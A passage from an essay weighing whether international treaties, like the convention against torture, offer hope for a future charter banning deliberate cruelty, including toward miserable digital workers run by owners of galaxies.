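Existing treaties give some grounds for hope. China, Cuba, Saudi Arabia, the United States and the Vatican have all joined the convention against torture despite their many disagreements. However, joining was easy because nobody could force members to comply, and many still torture prisoners. Iran and North Korea haven't joined. The survey on endless punishment is another reason for caution, because some participants would presumably want a ban on torture to exclude the very worst people, and a fanatic could put almost anyone in that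 category.

A ban on deliberate cruelty alone would still leave a lot of suffering legal. The owner of a galaxy might run billions of miserable digital workers because they were slightly cheaper than contented ones, and claim that their misery was only a side effect. A broader charter could forbid this, but each added rule would give someone another reason to refuse to sign. Owners who care only about profit are easier to pay off than sadists, so trade could prevent some of the remaining harm. This is a good reason to use the charter's one firm rule on deliberate cruelty.
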